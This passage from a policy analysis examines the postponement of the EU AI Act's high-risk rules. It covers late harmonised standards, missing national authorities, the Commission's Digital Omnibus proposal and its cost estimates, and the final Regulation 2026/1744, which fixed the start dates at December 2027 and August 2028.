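Standards are voluntary, which some of the appeals overlooked. Toffaletti wrote that companies must demonstrate compliance with standards that do not exist, but they only have to comply with the Act. Stage Olsen's remark that companies "can't comply" was too strong for the same reason. Companies could comply without the standards, but this does not answer the complaint that compliance was expensive and uncertain.

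Providers of biometric systems need an outside assessor if there are no standards, and a national "notifying authority" has to approve assessors before they can work. Many countries had not appointed such an authority. A provider may go to an assessor in another country, but a shortage of assessors would have affected providers in every country.

A second objection is that some of the companies asking for more time may share responsibility for the delay, if industry dominates the committee that writes the standards. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it does. The Commission told a complainant that the committee shares its minutes and list of participants only among the participants, and the European Ombudsman questioned whether the public could know which interests they represented. Kilian also reported an imbalance of participation and influence. Consumers had some voice, though, as the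 European consumer body ANEC worked on the first AI Act standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

Even if large companies dominate the committee, that does not show that they worked slowly on purpose. The objection also barely applies to the SME Alliance, whose members are the least likely to have experts to spare for committee work. It applies more to multinationals that have seats on the committee and also asked for a pause.

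A pause would also delay protections for the people these systems assess. From August 2026, the maker of new CV-sorting software would have had to examine its data for bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objects that the EU reopened the Act before some of its most important safeguards had started to apply. Data protection and anti-discrimination law cover many of the same decisions, so a rejected applicant still has some protection, but discrimination is hard to prove without records of how the software worked. The Alliance did not weigh this loss of protection in its letter. The loss is also hard to quantify, and the rules would have achieved less in countries that had no authority to enforce them.

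### Did the prospect of a pause slow the work?

The last objection is that a pause removes the pressure to finish. At a round table on 22 September 2025, some governments asked for a limited suspension of the high-risk rules because the standards were late. Stieffatre reported that the host, the digital rights group CDT Europe, called the debate a "vicious circle" that could lead governments to put off appointing their authorities. Missing authorities were already one of the reasons for a pause, so putting off appointments would strengthen the case for one. In the same month, 31 civil society organisations warned Virkkunen that talk of stopping the clock would make governments more hesitant, according to MLex's *Civil society organizations urge swift implementation of EU AI Act* (2025). Standerski had the same worry about companies' work on standards.

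Deadlines clearly had some effect on the standards bodies. In October 2025, with August 2026 still the legal date, they decided to speed up delayed standards, at some loss of quality, by skipping the final vote on those that did well in the public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC said the comments from the enquiry would be dealt with in the next version, and called the step exceptional and temporary.

The first standard came roughly when the standards bodies had forecast it, although the Commission had proposed a delay in the meantime. CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, on quality management for providers of high-risk systems, in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). On 14 October the Commission cited it in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*), so a provider that follows it is now presumed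 to meet the Act's quality management requirements. It appears to be the only AI Act standard with that status so far.

The committee had 18 published documents and 35 in development in July 2026, according to ILNAS. Not all of them matter for the high-risk rules, and the total differs from the Alliance's 45, so the two counts do not show a trend. The drafts included the standards on risk management, data quality, bias, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity, which cover most of the requirements for high-risk systems. Without the delay, the Annex III rules would have started a few weeks later with only one new standard published and none yet approved.

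National authorities are harder to count. The Alliance's figure of eight probably came from the Commission's list of single points of contact, the national bodies that deal with the EU and the public. That list still had eight entries in March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). An undated version in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of the eight as awaiting a final national decision. Cabas Arráiz (2026) found in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* that the Commission's lists also lag behind national law.

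The Future of Life Institute made a better count, based on national laws up to 17 June 2026. Nine member states had appointed both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, twelve had done so partly, and six had appointed neither. The legal deadline was 2 August 2025. The number of states with both authorities has probably risen since the count, as Poland's lower house had passed its law a few days earlier and Germany's was before parliament.

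These figures only weakly support the idea of a vicious circle. Of the nine governments that had publicly backed some kind of delay, three (Denmark, Finland and Lithuania) had appointed both authorities by June 2026. Six of the other eighteen had done the same. The share is a third in both groups, so governments that wanted a pause were no slower than the rest. Talk of a pause may have slowed all 27 equally, which this comparison would not show, but many were already behind in June 2025, when that talk had barely begun.

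## The Digital Omnibus: the Commission's proposal and the law adopted in 2026

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came out on 19 November 2025, one day after France and Germany backed a 12-month delay. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules because the standards, other compliance tools and many of the national authorities were behind schedule. Unlike the chief executives and the two governments, it did not ask for a fixed number of months.

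### Rules that start when the tools are ready

Under the proposal, the rules for Annex III systems would start six months after the Commission formally decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, and those for Annex I systems twelve months after that decision. With or without a decision, the rules would start no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. This limited the delay to 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems.

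| If the Commission decided on | Annex III rules would start on | Annex I rules would start on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 1 July 2028 |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |

The European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, says this design was chosen because the original timetable did not match the time needed for preparations. The design also addressed both worries Standerski had raised in June, since the trigger tied the start of the rules to the tools and the backstop dates ensured that the rules would eventually start.

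The Commission gave itself wide discretion to decide what was "adequate". The tools could include harmonised standards, common specifications and its own guidelines, and it told the officials that it was already writing guidelines to substitute for the most delayed standards. So it could have started the rules with many standards still missing. It would also have made the decision alone, because Parliament and the Council would not have had the veto they have over delegated acts, which the Commission commonly uses to fill in the details of a law.

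The Commission cited delays in setting up national enforcement authorities as a reason for postponing the rules, but it did not make their start date depend on those authorities being ready. The rules could therefore have taken effect in countries where nobody was able to enforce them. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, the policy analyst Laura Caroli considers the governments' delays a bigger factor than the late standards, because companies can comply without standards, but the Act legally requires national enforcement.

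The postponement also affected Article 86 of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems play a part in important decisions about them. No system legally counts as high-risk until the section that defines high-risk systems applies. The Commission did not propose to postpone Article 86, but it told the officials that the article would have no practical effect until then.

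### The rest of the proposal

The Commission left the dates for general-purpose models as they were. It also kept 2 August 2026 as the starting date for marking AI-generated content, but gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 February 2027. It explained that adding marks to a finished product takes longer, and that a code of practice on marking was still being prepared.

The Commission also wanted to replace companies' duty to ensure "AI literacy" among their staff with a duty for governments and the Commission to encourage it. Providers that judged a system in a sensitive field not to be high-risk would no longer have to register it. Mid-sized companies would get some of the lighter paperwork requirements that small firms had, and more companies could use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. The AI Office would run an EU-level sandbox and supervise many systems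 built on general-purpose models.

### The estimated savings

The Commission expected all this to save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) calculates every item as a yearly amount. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives a maximum of €429.5 million, apparently because it counts only companies and leaves out the €3.7 million that public authorities would save when the AI Office took over some of their work.

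The largest estimated saving, €222.75 million, comes from dropping the AI-literacy duty, not from the delay. Commission staff multiplied the number of EU companies that have ten or more employees and use AI, roughly 222,750, by an assumed cost of €1,000 each. The number of companies comes from official statistics, but the €1,000 is a rough guess. In a survey of companies that had joined the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for early compliance, 36% put the yearly cost between zero and €10,000.

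The new timeline accounts for €68 million to €204 million. Staff started from the Commission's original estimate that providers of high-risk systems would together spend up to €100 million to €500 million a year on compliance, plus about €100 million on verification, if standards were available. They then assumed that these costs would be 34% higher without standards:

0.34 × (€100 million + €100 million) = €68 million

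0.34 × (€500 million + €100 million) = €204 million

The 34% also comes from the AI Pact survey. In it, 20% of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, 27% expected a rise of 20% to 50%, and 40% gave no figure. The average is 34% if each range is counted at its midpoint, the top group at 80%, and those who gave no figure at zero. Leaving out those who gave no figure would raise the average to about 57% and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million.

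The estimate is cautious in that respect, but the evidence for it is thin. The percentages are consistent with 15 answers or a multiple of 15, so the sample was probably very small, and the respondents stood to benefit from a delay. The saving is also temporary, because the extra cost disappears once the standards exist.

### Was the change only technical?

The Commission normally compares the options for a major law in an impact assessment. This time it published only the staff document, saying the amendments were "technical in nature" and left no policy options worth comparing. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, accused the Commission of using a procedure for minor amendments to make far-reaching changes. The European Parliamentary Research Service pointed out that the Commission's own guidance calls for an assessment whenever it can choose between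 policies.

The Commission could answer that legislators had already approved the underlying rules and that it had consulted companies and the public. A full assessment might also have run past August 2026. But the Commission could have proposed fixed dates, a 12-month delay like the one France and Germany wanted, or a separate law that only moved the dates, as it had done for sustainability reporting. Caroli called it "very tricky" to put the postponement in the same text as the other changes. If negotiators had got stuck on any of those changes, the old deadline would have arrived before the postponement was adopted.

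### A start date that could move

Two days after the proposal, SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that the uncertain timing could make the rules more complex. CCIA Europe had asked in June 2025 for a pause until everything was ready, but now wanted the backstop dates to be the only dates.

The European Commission replied that the backstop dates made the timetable predictable and that it would update companies on the tools' progress. This made the latest possible date clear but left the earliest uncertain. A maker of hiring software could have learned on 1 December 2026 that it had until 1 June 2027, six months away and half the time Kilian thought companies needed. A careful company would have prepared for the earliest plausible date and so gained much less from the delay.

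Other business groups preferred to tie the start date to the standards. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted it to depend on official guidance as well, and two telecoms associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, asked for a full year after the standards were in place. Their position also had merit, because standards may not be ready by a fixed date, as had just happened. The two sides disagreed about whether it is worse for a company not to know the date or not to know whether the guidance will arrive before it.

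### Systems sold before the deadline

Article 111 of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A later start therefore exempts more systems. In April, Soares (2026) warned in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the delay could leave some of the most sensitive systems permanently outside the Act's oversight.

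The Omnibus also specifies that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a particular "type and model", the exemption lets it go on selling identical units after the rules start. A company that first sells an exam-scoring system to private schools in November 2027 could keep selling the same version for years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

The exemption, which was already in the original Act, spares companies from rebuilding products that were legal when they sold them. But a significant change in design brings a system under the full rules, and most software changes often. The bans in Article 5 apply to old and new systems alike, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whatever their age. The exemption therefore covers mainly private systems that change little, and their number will depend on what authorities accept as a significant change.

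Still, the objection undermines one of the Commission's arguments for skipping the impact assessment. The Commission expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the amendments did not alter the range of regulated systems. But the later date permanently exempts some systems that the original date would have covered.

### The negotiations in 2026

*European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) reported that members of the European Parliament criticised the retreat on the day of the proposal. Parliament nevertheless accepted the delay quickly. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March. According to Soares, both positions put the start of the high-risk rules in December 2027 or August 2028.

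Negotiators found it harder to agree on AI in products already covered by other safety laws. In March, industry associations had asked the EU to regulate AI in these products only through those laws, which are listed in Annex I of the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but disagreement over Annex I delayed it. They reached one on 7 May. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June.

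The Official Journal published the new law on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would have started. The procedure took eight months, compared with under seven weeks for the sustainability delay.

| Rule | Commission's proposal | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules, Annex III | Six months after a decision, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
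| High-risk rules, Annex I | Twelve months after a decision, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI content, systems already on the market | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | No change | No change |

### What Parliament and the Council changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has no trigger that would let the Commission decide when the rules start. Parliament and the Council instead turned the backstop dates into fixed ones, which companies could plan around. In the recitals, they called on the Commission to have the compliance tools ready in time, to provide legal certainty and avoid further delays.

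Fixing the date probably added little to the delay. With the first standards due in late 2026, a decision based on them could hardly have started the Annex III rules before the middle of 2027, though one based on the Commission's guidelines alone could have started them sooner. The fixed date has the same weakness as the backstop it replaced, because the rules will start in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing.

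Parliament and the Council also cut the extra time for marking AI-generated content from six months to four, although CCIA Europe had asked for a full year. They said providers needed a transition to adapt without disrupting the market, but did not explain why they had shortened it. One likely reason is that systems already in use produce most of the unmarked content, so a long transition would have delayed most of the benefit. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, makes clear in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that other transparency duties, such as disclosing deepfakes, got no extra time.

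The ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images was new. Legislators said the spread of "nudification" apps, which produce nude images of real people, made it urgent. The ban covers realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to make such images, or if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and it has not taken reasonable safety measures. An organisation that uses AI breaks the ban only if it sets out to make such images. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

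Some of the Commission's proposed simplifications were adopted only in part. Companies must still support AI literacy among their staff, but they need not guarantee any particular level, so the saving is probably smaller than the €222.75 million the Commission estimated. Providers must still register systems they have judged not to be high-risk, though they can provide less information. Europe's data protection authorities had opposed dropping either duty. Commission staff had put the burden of registration at only about €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total.

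The final law did much more than delay the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Those requirements will no longer apply directly to makers of machinery, and the Commission must instead write equivalent ones into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products under Annex I, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit AI Act requirements where another safety law protects people at least as well. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not make a product high-risk unless its failure would endanger someone.

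### More time, but the same Act?

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo disagrees with that last point. In a September 2026 article for Verfassungsblog, she called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the Act's main faults lie in its design. The standards have to work in fields as different as healthcare and policing, so one that suits hospitals may be of little use to the police. Few notified bodies can assess a product under several EU laws at once. Companies that join a sandbox accept close supervision and get little in return, since acting in good faith protects them from fines but not from liability for harm. For sandboxes, too, legislators mainly moved a deadline, giving governments until August 2027 to open them.

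Some of the problems were about timing, though Raposo is right that a later date does not make a standard more useful or train assessors. A company that needs a standard is better off if the rules start after the standard is published, and the committee was still drafting most of them. The new provisions on machinery and other products are also meant to reduce the overlap between laws, though she has reason to doubt how well they will work. Her complaint about the computing threshold for general-purpose models is weaker. She objects that only a few leading developers can tell whether a model crosses it, but those are the developers whose models it is supposed to cover.

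The civil society organisation The Good Lobby, like Raposo, welcomed the ban on intimate images because it addressed a concrete harm. It said the real test was whether the EU would use the extra time to make the Act work for people and firms without large resources.

The Commission has begun a broader review, the Digital Fitness Check, that could take up such questions. It launched the review together with the Omnibus to study the combined effect of the EU's digital laws on competitiveness, and took public comments until 11 March 2026. The Commission says any further amendments would follow in the second half of its mandate, which begins around the middle of 2027. The Annex III rules start in December 2027, so the Commission could propose another round of changes to the high-risk rules before any company has had to follow them. It does not expect to evaluate the AI Act itself until 2029.
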